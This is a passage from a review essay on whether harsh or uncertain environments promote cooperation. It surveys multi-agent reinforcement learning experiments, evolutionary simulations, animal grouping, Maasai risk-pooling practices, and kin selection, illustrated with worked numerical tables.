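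Two experiments would help settle this. Researchers could train a single agent in the same forest and see whether it clears the same pattern around itself. They could also replace one of the 30 trained agents with one that collects fruit but never cuts down a tree. Clearing would be a sacrifice that agents have reason to avoid if that agent earned more than the others, but self-protection if it burned.

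Some agents earned much more than the rest by roaming the grid for fruit. Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues call them "risk-takers" rather than "free-riders" because they didn't seem to reduce anyone else's reward. This isn't strong evidence against free-riding, because with 29 other agents maintaining the firebreaks, one freeloader might do very little damage and still depend entirely on their work.

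### Why animals bunch together

The huddle in the forest looks much like a flock or a shoal. Ivanov and Palamas (2022), in *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish three biological explanations for why prey form such groups: dilution of risk, predator confusion and the selfish herd.

With dilution, if a predator takes one animal from a group of ten, each has a 10% chance of being the victim. With confusion, the predator catches less because it has trouble following one target among many, so an animal that joins the group makes its neighbours safer as well as itself.

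In the biologist W. D. Hamilton's idea of a selfish herd, each animal uses the others as cover. *A Selfish Herd with a Target* (2024) explains this through each animal's "domain of danger", the area closer to that animal than to any other. If a predator appears at a random place and attacks the nearest animal, an animal with a larger domain is at greater risk.

Suppose three animals stand around the edge of a pond 12 metres in circumference, at 0, 2 and 7 metres. The animal at 7 metres then moves to 1 metre, between the other two:

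| Animal | Chance of attack before the move | Chance of attack after the move |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 metres | 29% | 46% |
| At 2 metres | 29% | 46% |
| The one that moves | 42% | 8% |

The predator still attacks one of the three, so the animal that moved became safer only by putting the others in more danger. Animals that group together in this way are competing for safety, even though they look more united than animals standing apart.

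How predators attack also affects whether prey evolve to swarm. *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (Olson, Knoester and Adami, 2013) simulated the evolution of 250 prey. Prey that faced no attacks scattered. Cohesive swarms took more than 5,000 generations to evolve when predators struck at random places, but fewer than 1,000 when predators always took the prey nearest the outside. Adding frequent attacks on the densest part of the group, like a whale swallowing krill, prevented swarms from evolving.

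In a further test, predators evolved too. Prey ended up with about 26 others nearby on average when crowding made them harder to catch, and about four when it didn't, though they were in danger in both cases.

### Learning to flock

The prey in those simulations inherited their behaviour. Learning agents can also form flocks, but some experiments reward them for it. In *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, Durve, Peruani and Celani (2019) penalised agents whenever they lost neighbours. The agents learned to steer in the same direction as their neighbours, which shows how a group can stay together. The experiment had no predator, so it can't show whether danger would bring a group together.

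Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, gave agents no reward for being near others. Prey lost a point when a predator touched them, predators gained a point, and both received a small penalty for moving. After 2,000 episodes with three predators and ten prey, the average distance from a prey agent to its nearest neighbour had fallen from 22% to 19% of the largest distance possible. Alignment changed more clearly, with a measure of how closely neighbours' headings matched rising from 0.65, about what chance would produce, to 0.82.

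The prey still moved in the same direction when the researchers took the predators away after training, so they weren't just fleeing from the same thing. Prey trained with one predator developed the behaviour slightly more slowly than prey trained with three, and prey trained with none didn't develop it. But prey without predators had almost nothing to learn, since only the penalty for moving affected their reward. All the prey shared one policy, so the experiment couldn't show whether some would do better by leaving the flock.

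Flocking may not reduce the number of prey a predator catches. Ivanov and Palamas trained two kinds of prey, one of which always knew where the predator was. They sometimes swap the names of the two kinds, but consistently report that the kind that formed groups lost more members to the predator. They conclude that grouping can prolong an individual's life without making the predator less successful overall.

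### Leaving the swarm

In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2019), prey learned to swarm, which seemed to be bad for all of them. Each agent earned 1 point for every step it survived and lost 1,000 if the predator caught it. The predator chose a random target among the prey within range, so an agent could escape by staying near others. The researchers trained one agent at a time and regularly copied its policy to the rest.

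Hahn and colleagues compared the swarming learners with agents that followed a fixed rule of turning directly away from the predator and ignoring other agents. The agents following the fixed rule scattered and survived longer. To explain why the learners hadn't discovered this rule, the researchers compared the swarm to mutual defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with staying in the group as the selfish choice. All the agents would live longer if they scattered together, but an agent that leaves the swarm alone becomes an easy target.

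The follow-up, *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2020), changed the picture. The agents had trained in groups of ten, but the earlier tests had used larger groups in the same space. The researchers now mixed swarming and scattering agents in groups of ten, and measured how many steps each kind survived on average:

| Scattering agents (out of ten) | Survival when scattering | Survival when swarming |
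|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 517 |
| 1 | 415 | 561 |
| 4 | 576 | 612 |
| 5 | 620 | 619 |
| 6 | 642 | 614 |
| 7 | 619 | 610 |
| 8 | 575 | 598 |
| 10 | 183 | – |

In the conditions they had trained for, ten swarming agents survived almost three times as long as ten scattering ones, so by learning to swarm, the agents had found the better rule for everyone to follow. But when six agents scattered and four swarmed, both kinds outlived the agents in a pure swarm, so the learners had missed a better mixture.

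No agent could reach that mixture alone. The first to leave the swarm would survive 415 steps instead of 517, while the nine that stayed would live longer, presumably because the predator had an easier target. Leaving helps an agent only once four others have left. With seven scattering and three swarming, no agent gains by switching. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one of them better for everyone, so it is closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The training method also ruled out any mixture because it gave every agent the same policy.

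These figures depend on the size of the area. When the researchers doubled its length and width, ten scattering agents clearly outlived ten swarming ones. Caught agents also reappeared in the densest part of the swarm, so the scattering agents began each new life with some cover.

### Predators and hunger in the same world

Most of these experiments vary danger or food, but not both. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) varied both, one at a time. Every prey agent inherited numbers that determined how rewarding or unpleasant it found food, movement, predators and other prey. It then learned from scratch how to move during its life. Agents with enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited slightly altered numbers.

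When predators had wider mouths, which made them better hunters, prey evolved to find one another's company more rewarding. When food grew back more slowly, more prey evolved to find company unpleasant. Both changes made life harder for the prey, but they had opposite effects on whether the prey stayed together.

The comparison has two limitations. With less food, the average number of predators also fell, from about 23 to 18.5, so the hungrier prey were in less danger and had less need for company. The researchers also excluded runs in which a population died out, including eight of the 13 runs with the most food.

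A third version replaced the predators with pits that didn't move. Agents needed 10 to 20 units of energy to survive, and falling into a pit took away 10. In all five reported runs, the agents came to dislike company. A companion can distract a predator, but it can't make a pit less dangerous and it still eats the food nearby. A hazard seems to favour grouping only if the presence of others changes the risk.

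Even against predators, grouping wasn't the only solution. In one run, a family line that stayed in groups lived alongside another whose members were more solitary and turned away more sharply from predators. The more solitary line eventually became the larger.

### Danger and help

Kanagawa and Doya's prey could approach or avoid one another, but they could not warn, feed or defend one another. Other recent experiments measure help directly. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents to keep their own internal state healthy. The agents helped a partner only when the partner's distress also affected their own state, not when they could merely see it.

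Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested a similar mechanism under different levels of hardship. An agent in a corridor could fetch food from one end and either eat it or carry it to a partner at the other end. Sanyal varied how strongly the partner's distress affected the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. When living and moving used little energy, the agent delivered the food at every tested strength from 0.25 upwards. When they used a medium or high amount of energy, it never did, even at full strength.

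Hardship therefore stopped the agent from helping even when its partner's distress affected it as much as before. But the agent didn't learn; it was a hand-built planner that looked ten steps ahead. The hardship was also higher energy use, which is closer to scarcity than to danger. The corridor contained a hazard, but Sanyal didn't vary it.

*Collective defense of honeybee colonies* (López-Incera, Nouvian and colleagues, 2020) simulates bees that learn whether to sting a predator based on the amount of alarm pheromone in the air. The model can vary how often predators attack and how fast they kill. But training reinforces whatever benefits the colony, so a bee never has to choose between its own interest and the colony's.

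The collective-risk game is better evidence that danger can make agents give up more to help the group, because its agents contributed more as the risk of a shared loss rose. But contributing is a ready-made choice in that game, whereas the agents in the forest had to discover that cutting down the right trees would keep them safe.

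## Variable and uncertain rewards

Harshness can also take the form of variable rewards. Papers on cooperation often call this "environmental uncertainty", but they also use the term when agents don't know which game they are playing. For example, herders who know that drought strikes one year in ten have variable incomes, and they can cope by sharing gains and losses. But sharing doesn't help them find out whether this year's grass will feed everyone's cattle, and until they know that, they can't tell whether their neighbours are rivals.

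### Sharing good and bad luck

Suppose two agents each independently find either 0 or 10 units of food a day, with equal chance, and can't store any. If each needs 4 units to survive the day, an agent on its own survives half the time. If the two share equally, which is called risk pooling, each survives three quarters of the time, because they starve only when both find nothing.

If each needs 6 units, equal sharing lowers the chance of survival to one quarter. When only one agent finds food, each gets 5 and both die, whereas without sharing the lucky one would have lived. A lucky agent can avoid this by giving away only what it can spare:

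| Rule | Survival if each needs 4 | Survival if each needs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 50% | 50% |
| Share equally | 75% | 25% |
| Give only what you can spare | 75% | 50% |

Pooling also depends on the agents having separate luck. If both always find food on the same days, sharing changes nothing.

Average income is 5 under every rule, so an agent that learns only to maximise its expected reward has no reason to share. It would break even if its partner always shared in return and lose income otherwise.

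Death can change this, because a dead agent earns nothing more. When each agent needs 4, an agent has about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten days alone and about a 5.6% chance if the agents share equally.

Sharing can also be worthwhile if agents are risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit of food adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of the amount of food, an agent's average daily utility is 1.58 alone and 1.91 with equal sharing. But even a risk-averse agent that has just found 10 units does better that day by keeping them, so it needs some reason to expect help later.

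People don't always need a partner to cope with variable rewards. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* describes other ways people manage risk, such as storing resources, relying less on variable sources, and making losses rarer or smaller. Storage may work best when losses are frequent but mild.

### Maasai herders

Maasai herders in East Africa pool risk through *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord". A herder asks a partner for animals only when in need, and the partner gives them unless doing so would endanger his own herd. The gift creates no debt, unlike a transfer under the Maasai system of *esile* ("debt"), which the recipient must repay.

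*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two systems in a simulation. Each of two households began with 70 animals and needed at least 64. Herds grew by an average of 3.4% a year but sometimes lost animals to drought or disease. Herds survived longest when the households gave according to need, next longest when they kept accounts, and for the shortest time when they exchanged nothing.

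Need-based giving had the greatest advantage over debt at intermediate levels of variability, when a loss took 20–30% of a herd or when the chance of a loss was 5–10% a year. Every herd survived when losses were very small or rare, and every herd failed when they were very large or frequent.

Keeping accounts works less well than need-based giving because a herder who can't repay gets no further help, and the lender loses a partner who might have recovered and helped in return. Need-based giving also requires no memory of past exchanges, so it could be easier for simple agents to carry out.

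Learning agents may find it hard to discover, though. Neither system reliably beat having no exchange unless herders agreed to at least 80% of the requests they could meet. Aktipis and colleagues compare the choice between the two systems to a Stag Hunt, because each works best when both partners use it. Untrained agents that gave about half the time would gain little from giving and might learn to stop. The simulated herders followed fixed rules, so the study doesn't test this.

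In *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021) extended the model to networks of 30 to 100 households and varied how often a loss struck all of them at once. Fewer herds survived as shared losses became more common. When the probability that a loss was shared rose above 0.7, need-based giving did no better than debt, and both did badly.

Over 19 years in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, drought and epidemics struck people and livestock across the Maasai's region. Social relations broke down, and Maasai groups fought a civil war. According to Campennì and colleagues, herders often look for partners in different ecological zones, which makes it less likely that a herder and a partner will need help at the same time.

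One possible reason scarcity did not lead to sharing in many of the learning experiments is that it affected all agents at once. When apples regrow more slowly for everyone, no agent has a surplus while another goes without. To test risk pooling, researchers need to give agents rewards that vary independently, a way to share, and a reason to avoid running out.

### When variable income favours cooperation

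In *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007) treated adversity as a low average and uncertainty as a high variance. They argued that adversity makes an animal's income more variable, and that this variability favours cooperation.

The first step relies on animals ignoring food that isn't worth collecting. Suppose items of size 2, 4, 6 and 8 are equally common, which gives a variance of 5. In a colder or more dangerous place, the smallest items may no longer be worth the effort. If the animal ignores them, it gets 0, 4, 6 or 8 from each find, and the variance rises to 8.75. Andras and colleagues prove that variance rises in this way as long as the animal still accepts more than half of what it finds.

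The researchers tested the second step in simulated populations of about 1,500 agents, each with an inherited probability of cooperating. At every time step, each agent played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one of its ten nearest neighbours. The result set the agent's average income, and its actual income varied randomly around that average. An agent that couldn't meet its living costs died. Agents that lived to the end of their lifespan left offspring nearby, and richer agents left more. The researchers ran 20 populations at each of three levels of income variance. Among the populations that survived, those with more variable income were more cooperative.

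Andras and colleagues compare cooperation here to joining an insurance scheme, though they say they have no mathematical explanation for the result. But the payoff rules they describe provide no insurance. Cooperating raises two agents' average income, but each still draws its own income with the same variance as everyone else.

A simpler explanation is that a higher average can matter more for survival when income is variable. Suppose an agent needs 6 units, and average income is 12 among cooperators and 10 among defectors:

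| Standard deviation of income | Cooperators that fall short | Defectors that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.9% |

The cooperators' advantage grows from about 2 percentage points to about 9. This still doesn't explain why a defector among cooperators wouldn't do best. Cooperators need to meet one another more often than they would by chance, and they probably do here because offspring start near their parents and siblings. Counting only surviving populations may also have left out those in which defectors took over.

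The simulation also leaves part of the argument untested. An animal that ignores small food items gets less food on average, and the amount it gets varies more, but the researchers changed only the variance.

These results don't apply directly to an agent that can't die and learns only from expected reward, though noise might still affect which behaviour it learns. Goll and colleagues cite two studies reporting that random fluctuations increased cooperation among reinforcement learners. This may be because fluctuations sometimes move agents out of mutual defection, as random mistakes can in a Stag Hunt.

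### Not knowing which game it is

In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) kept the rewards the same but gave agents unreliable information about them. Two agents, drawn from a group of ten, each had four coins to contribute or keep. The game multiplied the contributions by a factor *f* and divided the result equally between the two, so each coin returned *f*/2 to the agent that contributed it. Contributing was in an agent's own interest only if *f* was above 2. If *f* was between 1 and 2, the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

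The agents trained on factors spread evenly between 0.5 and 3.5. In some runs they saw the true factor, and in others they saw it with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, which is large for a range only 3 wide.

The last column below shows how often an ideal self-interested agent would contribute given noisy information. Because the factors average 2, this agent should contribute whenever the number it sees is above 2.

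| True factor | Contributions without noise | Contributions with noise | Ideal agent with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 77% |

At a factor of 3.5, even an ideal agent would contribute less often with noise, because it would sometimes mistake a good game for a bad one. The trained agents did much worse than an ideal agent would, so the noise also seems to have made it harder for them to learn when to contribute.

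The sharp fall at 1.5 is harder to interpret. Self-interested agents should keep their coins at this factor, and simpler Q-learners did so when they could see its true value. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the agents contributed 78% of the time partly because their training included so many games in which contributing paid. Noise may therefore have removed some cooperation that was already a mistake.

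Two changes restored some of the lost cooperation. Tracking each agent's reputation raised contributions at 3.5 from 40% to 65%. Rewarding agents mostly for what they would earn against a copy of themselves raised contributions to 78%. But the second change also raised contributions at 0.5 from 9% to 31%, where contributing left both agents worse off.

In a follow-up, *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), agents played in groups of four, with factors from 0.5 to 6.5. The same amount of noise now increased contributions in games where agents did better by keeping their coins. Both results make sense if noise causes agents to confuse the games and so behave more alike in all of them, which can lower cooperation where it was high and raise it where it was low.

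### When ignorance helps

Noise can remove a social dilemma. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, studied two idealised learners that were equally likely to face a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt and sometimes mistook one game for the other.

Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5 in the Stag Hunt. In both games, mutual defection gives each agent 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. A lone defector gets 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3 in the Stag Hunt. If both agents know which game they are in, they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can cooperate in the Stag Hunt. If neither knows, they can only respond to the average of the two games. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 4, and defecting against a cooperator gives 3.5, so cooperation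 is stable.

| Who knows which game it is | Average reward of agent A | Average reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Only A | 4.5 | 2.5 |

In this example, cooperating in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt becomes stable once agents misidentify the game more than a third of the time. At lower error rates, they still defect whenever they think they are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of those games are actually Stag Hunts, so a little noise only does harm.

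Barfuss and Mann found the same pattern. As noise increased, rewards first fell, and then mutual cooperation became stable above a critical noise level. Agents from some starting points still ended up defecting. When only one agent was uncertain, it learned to always cooperate, and the informed agent exploited it.

Ignorance is an unreliable basis for cooperation. In the table, if only one agent finds out which game it is in, its reward rises from 4 to 4.5, but if both find out, each gets only 3. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority or some feature of the environment may need to keep everyone equally uninformed.

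Agents that can't tell a good year from a bad one may cooperate more or less than informed agents, depending on whether cooperation is worthwhile on average across the years they might be in.

### Risk-averse and risk-seeking agents

The follow-up by Orzan and colleagues also tested attitudes to risk. Each agent's utility was its share of the group's return raised to the power β, plus the coins it had kept. In the paper's terms, agents with β below 1 are risk-averse and those with β above 1 are risk-seeking. Agents with β at 0.5 contributed less in every game, with or without noise, and agents with β at 2 or more contributed much more.

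We can see why from the two-player game with a factor of 1.5. If the other player contributes, an agent that also contributes gets a share of 6, and one that keeps its coins gets a share of 3 plus its own 4 coins:

| β | Value of contributing | Value of keeping the coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 36 | 13 |

This calculation involves no randomness. Raising β makes shared rewards count for more relative to the coins an agent keeps. The paper's stated criterion also applies β to an agent's average return, not to each outcome separately, so the agent would be indifferent between a steady income of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents contribute less when they value shared rewards less, but weak evidence about aversion to variance.

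Real risk aversion could make an agent more or less cooperative. Contributing to a public good can be a gamble, since the return depends on what others do, so a cautious agent might keep its coins. But pooling food makes income steadier, so the same agent might want to share. An agent that needs 6 units when the average is 5 has reason to seek risk and to refuse equal sharing, because only an unusually good day will keep it alive.

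### Paying to avoid a disaster

In the collective-risk game of *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, 200 agents played in random groups of six. Each agent started with 1 unit of wealth and could contribute 0.1. If at least three contributed, all six kept their remaining wealth. Otherwise, each agent had a probability *r* of losing 70% of it.

The agents learned from the logarithm of their wealth, so losing a given amount reduced their reward more when they had less. If only average wealth mattered, the risk *r* would have to be above about 14% for a group to do better when everyone contributed to joint protection than when no one did. Using the logarithm lowers this threshold to about 9%.

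As in De Jaegher's threshold games, an agent's contribution matters only if it is decisive. Here, that happens when exactly two of the other five agents contribute. If each contributes half the time, the chance of this is about 31%, and contributing is worthwhile only if *r* is above about 28%.

Raising *r* in this game mainly increases the expected loss. The loss is least predictable when *r* is 0.5 and fully predictable when *r* is 1. The finding that agents contributed more as *r* rose is therefore better evidence of how they respond to the size of a threat than of how they respond to variance.

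The trained agents also contributed more than their own interest required. At every level of risk tested, any one of them could have earned more by switching to defection if the others had not changed. The paper suggests that agents in a large population have trouble discovering this because the others are changing at the same time. If several agents defect more at once, their groups fail more often, so defecting seems less rewarding than it would if only one agent did it.

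Unequal risk made cooperation harder. The average risk stayed at 0.5, but half the agents faced a higher risk and the other half faced a risk lower by the same amount. The agents in more danger contributed more, but not enough to make up for the drop among the safer ones. Groups met the target less often as the gap widened, with the steepest fall when half the population faced no risk. When the gap was small compared with the average risk, it made little difference.

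People may also be unsure when a disaster will come. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization (2020)* reports that this uncertainty made people more likely to respond to one another's contributions but also made groups more divided.

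## Death, kinship and selection across generations

Most of the learning agents described so far can't really die. In Gathering, an agent that gets shot returns later, and the program resets the world after every game. Harsh conditions can lower an agent's reward in one game, but that agent still plays in the next one.

In nature, hardship also changes which animals remain in the population. Similarly, in the simulation by Ibbotson and colleagues, starvation removed the hare hunters and left the stag hunters to meet one another. Deaths thin out the population, and if young animals settle near their parents, many of an animal's neighbours will be relatives. These effects build up over generations, so a reset at the end of every game prevents them.

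### When exploited partners die

*High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (2025) isolates one effect of death in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either always cooperates or always defects. After every round, players must cover a survival cost from what they earned, and a player that falls short may die, leaving its partner with nobody to play against. A population of cooperators can resist a rare defector if

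x / z > T / R

where x is the number of rounds that mutual cooperation lasts on average, z is the number of rounds that exploitation lasts, and T and R are the usual payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual cooperation.

Suppose T is 5, R is 3, a game lasts up to ten rounds, and only exploited cooperators are at risk of dying:

| Exploited cooperator's chance of surviving each round | Average rounds of exploitation | Defector's total | Total for each of two cooperators |
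|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 33 | 30 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 0% | 1 | 5 | 30 |

Harsh conditions protect cooperation here because a defector soon kills the partner it depends on. If conditions are so harsh that even two cooperators die after one round, cooperation loses this advantage.

The result holds only if the defector cannot replace its victim. If it found a new cooperator every round, it would earn 5 each time and do better than the cooperators. The result also doesn't explain how cooperators became common. When exploited cooperators always die, a population of defectors can resist a lone cooperator too, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt, as in De Jaegher's common-enemy effect.

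### Cooperators lose first and recover later

Smaldino, Schank and McElreath (2013), in *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run*, studied a population in which defectors can look for new victims. Agents move around a grid and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with a neighbour when they find one. The payoffs are units of energy, and every agent loses a fixed amount of energy per step, called the cost of living. An agent dies when its energy runs out. An agent with 100 units can use 50 to produce an offspring, which appears in a neighbouring cell and behaves as its parent does.

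The table shows how much energy an agent gains or loses per step if an exploited cooperator loses 1 unit in the game:

| Agent and partner | No cost of living | Cost of living of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | +3 | +1.5 |
| Defector with cooperator | +5 | +3.5 |
| Cooperator with defector | −1 | −2.5 |
| Defector with defector | 0 | −1.5 |

At first, the cost of living helps defectors. With it, a defector that always finds a victim earns the energy for an offspring 2.3 times as fast as a cooperator with a cooperative partner, up from 1.7 times without it. The cost of living also reduces how long an exploited cooperator with 50 units of energy survives, from 50 steps to 20.

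Defectors that have killed off the nearby cooperators have only one another to play with. They could survive like this indefinitely if there were no cost of living, but with one, a defector with 50 units starves within 34 steps. Groups with few cooperators therefore die out, and the offspring of surviving cooperators spread into the empty space. Smaldino, Schank and McElreath found that harsher conditions increased the defectors' short-term advantage but led to more cooperators in the long run.

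Two student projects at Delft University of Technology rebuilt the model. van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith, in *Variability of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran it 120 times at each of four costs of living:

| Cost of living | Cooperators died out and defectors thrived | Nearly all agents died |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 runs | 0 runs |
| 0.75 | 0 runs | 7 runs |
| 1.5 | 0 runs | 20 runs |
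| 2.25 | 0 runs | 120 runs |

A moderate cost of living prevented defectors from taking over, but the highest cost killed every agent. At that level, two cooperators still gain 0.75 each per step, but an agent that spends a step looking for a partner loses 2.25, which takes three steps of mutual cooperation to recover. A study that reported only how cooperative the surviving populations were would miss these extinctions.

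In *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers found that raising the cost of living increased cooperation more than raising the loss cooperators suffer when exploited. This is probably because the cost of living also starves defectors, whereas the loss from exploitation affects only cooperators.

Gevers then let agents make mistakes and added a wider range of strategies, including some that copied their partner's last move. In harsh conditions with mistakes, strategies that forgave most defections did very well, as did unconditional cooperation. However, these tournaments ended as soon as the grid was full, sometimes after only 300 rounds. They show which strategies spread fastest into empty space, and defectors might still have overtaken the forgiving strategies later.

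### Fewer neighbours

Deaths can help cooperators by thinning out the population, which leaves survivors with fewer neighbours. Under a known rule for populations of constant size, cooperation spreads on a network when the benefit of an act divided by its cost is greater than the number of neighbours each individual has. If the benefit is three times the cost, cooperation would spread when individuals have two neighbours but not when they have four.

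*Altruism in populations at the extinction transition* (2019) found a similar result in a model where the population can shrink. As the background death rate rose, agents had fewer living neighbours, and a mixture of cooperators and defectors gave way to cooperators alone. In *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (2019), deaths helped cooperation by breaking up clusters that defectors had invaded. Small groups of cooperators could then grow again, while groups of defectors earned nothing. This happened only when the temptation to defect was high, and at low temptation more deaths only made the population sparser.

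Defectors can also create the empty space themselves. Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015), in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, point out that defectors may use up a shared good until the population collapses. The few survivors are spread unevenly, so some places happen to contain mostly cooperators, and these are the most likely to recover.

### Raising children in a harsh climate

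The grid model has no families, and its agents get food only by playing the game. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* (Smaldino, Newson and colleagues, 2013) tests the same idea in a model of people who help to raise one another's children. Cooperative adults give 90% of their resources to the mothers in their family group, and other adults give 10%. A family of ten adults with one unit each gives 7.4 units if eight of them cooperate, but only 2.6 if two do. If the children need 4 units, only the first family can raise them all.

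When a family grows large enough, it splits and takes over land left by families that died out. At 18, a child becomes a cooperator with a probability equal to the share of cooperators in its family. This is social learning, but the child does not check whether the behaviour it copies was successful. Cooperation spreads because cooperative families raise more children.

The researchers defined harshness in two ways. The first was the amount of resources needed to raise a child relative to the amount available. When this ratio was high, the population fell sharply as less cooperative families died out, then recovered as the others expanded, though in some runs it never recovered. When the ratio was lower, cooperators became less common.

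The second definition was a limit on how well people's bodies could adapt to their surroundings, as when a group moves from the tropics to the Arctic. People inherited a "genetic quality" that affected their health and how much food they could gather. As this improved, families needed fewer helpers and cooperation declined somewhat from its early peak. Capping the improvement kept cooperation higher but worsened the early fall in population. Even when childrearing was most demanding in the main version, cooperators never made up more than about 70% of the population in the long run.

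The starting share of cooperators didn't affect the long-run share, but it did affect whether the population survived the early decline. A population that became cooperative in better times might therefore survive a crisis that would destroy a selfish one.

Varying the demands of childrearing from year to year slightly reduced cooperation. Children need the most at birth, so a family with few helpers could have a baby in an easy year, and the child would need less by the time a bad year came. *Environmental stochasticity, resource heterogeneity, and the evolution of cooperation* reports a different result from a model with unpredictable rain. In that model, cooperation was most likely when food was also patchy and widely spaced, because non-cooperators soon exhausted the food nearby. The evidence from birds is also mixed, and Shen and Rubenstein (2026) argue that both harsh and mild environments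 can promote cooperative breeding.

The family model makes cooperation easier than a Prisoner's Dilemma does. Only women of childbearing age lose anything by helping, because what other adults keep for themselves doesn't improve their chances of survival. A selfish mother's children will also probably become cooperators if most of her family cooperate.

### Parents that feed their infants

In the models above, researchers wrote the cooperative and selfish strategies in advance. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues instead let behaviour evolve in neural networks. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid with plants to eat. Each agent's network stayed fixed for life, and its offspring inherited a slightly altered copy. Agents received no reward. They died if they ran out of energy and could reproduce if they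 had enough.

An agent could give a neighbour 20 units of its own energy, the amount in one plant. The researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from food, or by making their attempts to eat or move fail more often. Conditions for adults stayed the same.

Feeding an infant does nothing for the parent's own survival. It can still evolve according to Hamilton's rule, which states that a gene for helping spreads when

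rb > c

Here b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. The offspring were near-copies of one parent, so r was close to 1. In a species with two parents, r would be 0.5 and the benefit would have to be more than twice the cost.

Agents fed others more and favoured their own offspring more in worlds where being fed added more to an infant's lifespan. The relationship was clear, but differences in this benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in feeding (measured on a logarithmic scale) and an eighth of the variation in how strongly parents favoured their own young.

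To find out what feeding depended on, the researchers stopped agents from recognising their own offspring. In a separate test, they left recognition intact but placed newborns at random on the grid. Both changes weakened the link between harshness and feeding, but random placement weakened it considerably more, since a parent doesn't need to recognise its young if the nearest infant is usually its own.

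This is good evidence that harshness can lead agents to help others even when helping harms them, but only the recipients faced harsh conditions. If adults had also been short of food, each gift would have harmed the parent more. Hamilton's rule would then give no general answer about whether harshness favors helping, because b and c would both rise.

### Foragers that hold back

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) used a similar world in which food spread from existing food, as the apples do in Perolat and colleagues' game. Each agent's network had a memory, so the agent could respond to its experience even though the network didn't change during its life. The world ran for a million steps without a reset.

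In a study by Hamon and colleagues, food was plentiful at first, and agents that travelled widely did well. The population then grew until it had eaten nearly all the food. After that, some agents began to stay beside a patch of food and eat only occasionally, which gave the patch time to spread. The researchers note that a reset after each generation would have prevented this feedback between the population and its food supply.

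They then tested 50 evolved agents one at a time in small worlds with different amounts of food. They measured greediness as the share of 20-step periods with food in view during which the agent ate. Nine of the 50 were significantly greedier when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. The others showed no significant difference.

Each agent was alone in this test, so its greed was not a response to rivals. A more likely explanation is that waiting beside food is worthwhile only where there is enough of it to spread quickly. When the researchers allowed agents to reproduce during the test, the newcomers increased consumption, but the group later slowed down again.

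The restraint might also have helped the agents' offspring, which would inherit the patch, but the researchers left that question for later work. They started five simulations, three of which collapsed, and based their main analysis on one of the other two.

### Sharing among simulated households

The NeoCOOP model combines inheritance with learning to simulate Neolithic farming households that can ask one another for food. *Do Harsher Environments cause Selfish or Altruistic Behavior?* (Gower-Winter and Nitschke, 2022) found that households became less willing to help poorer ones when droughts were more frequent. *Extreme Environments Perpetuate Cooperation* used a later version of the model and concluded that extreme conditions favour altruism.

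The two papers seem to disagree partly because they use "harsh" differently. The second paper calls stress extreme when it comes in long, rare periods. Its simulations varied the food supply in waves, from one wave per run to 128, while keeping the average supply the same. In populations that began half altruistic and half selfish, sharing did better with eight waves or fewer, and selfishness did better with 16 or more. Both papers therefore found less sharing when stress was frequent.

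According to the first paper's summary, frequent stress widened differences in sharing between households of equal status. But the paper's detailed results describe a growing reluctance to give to poorer households. Households of equal status rarely asked each other for food, so their willingness to share with each other changed little.

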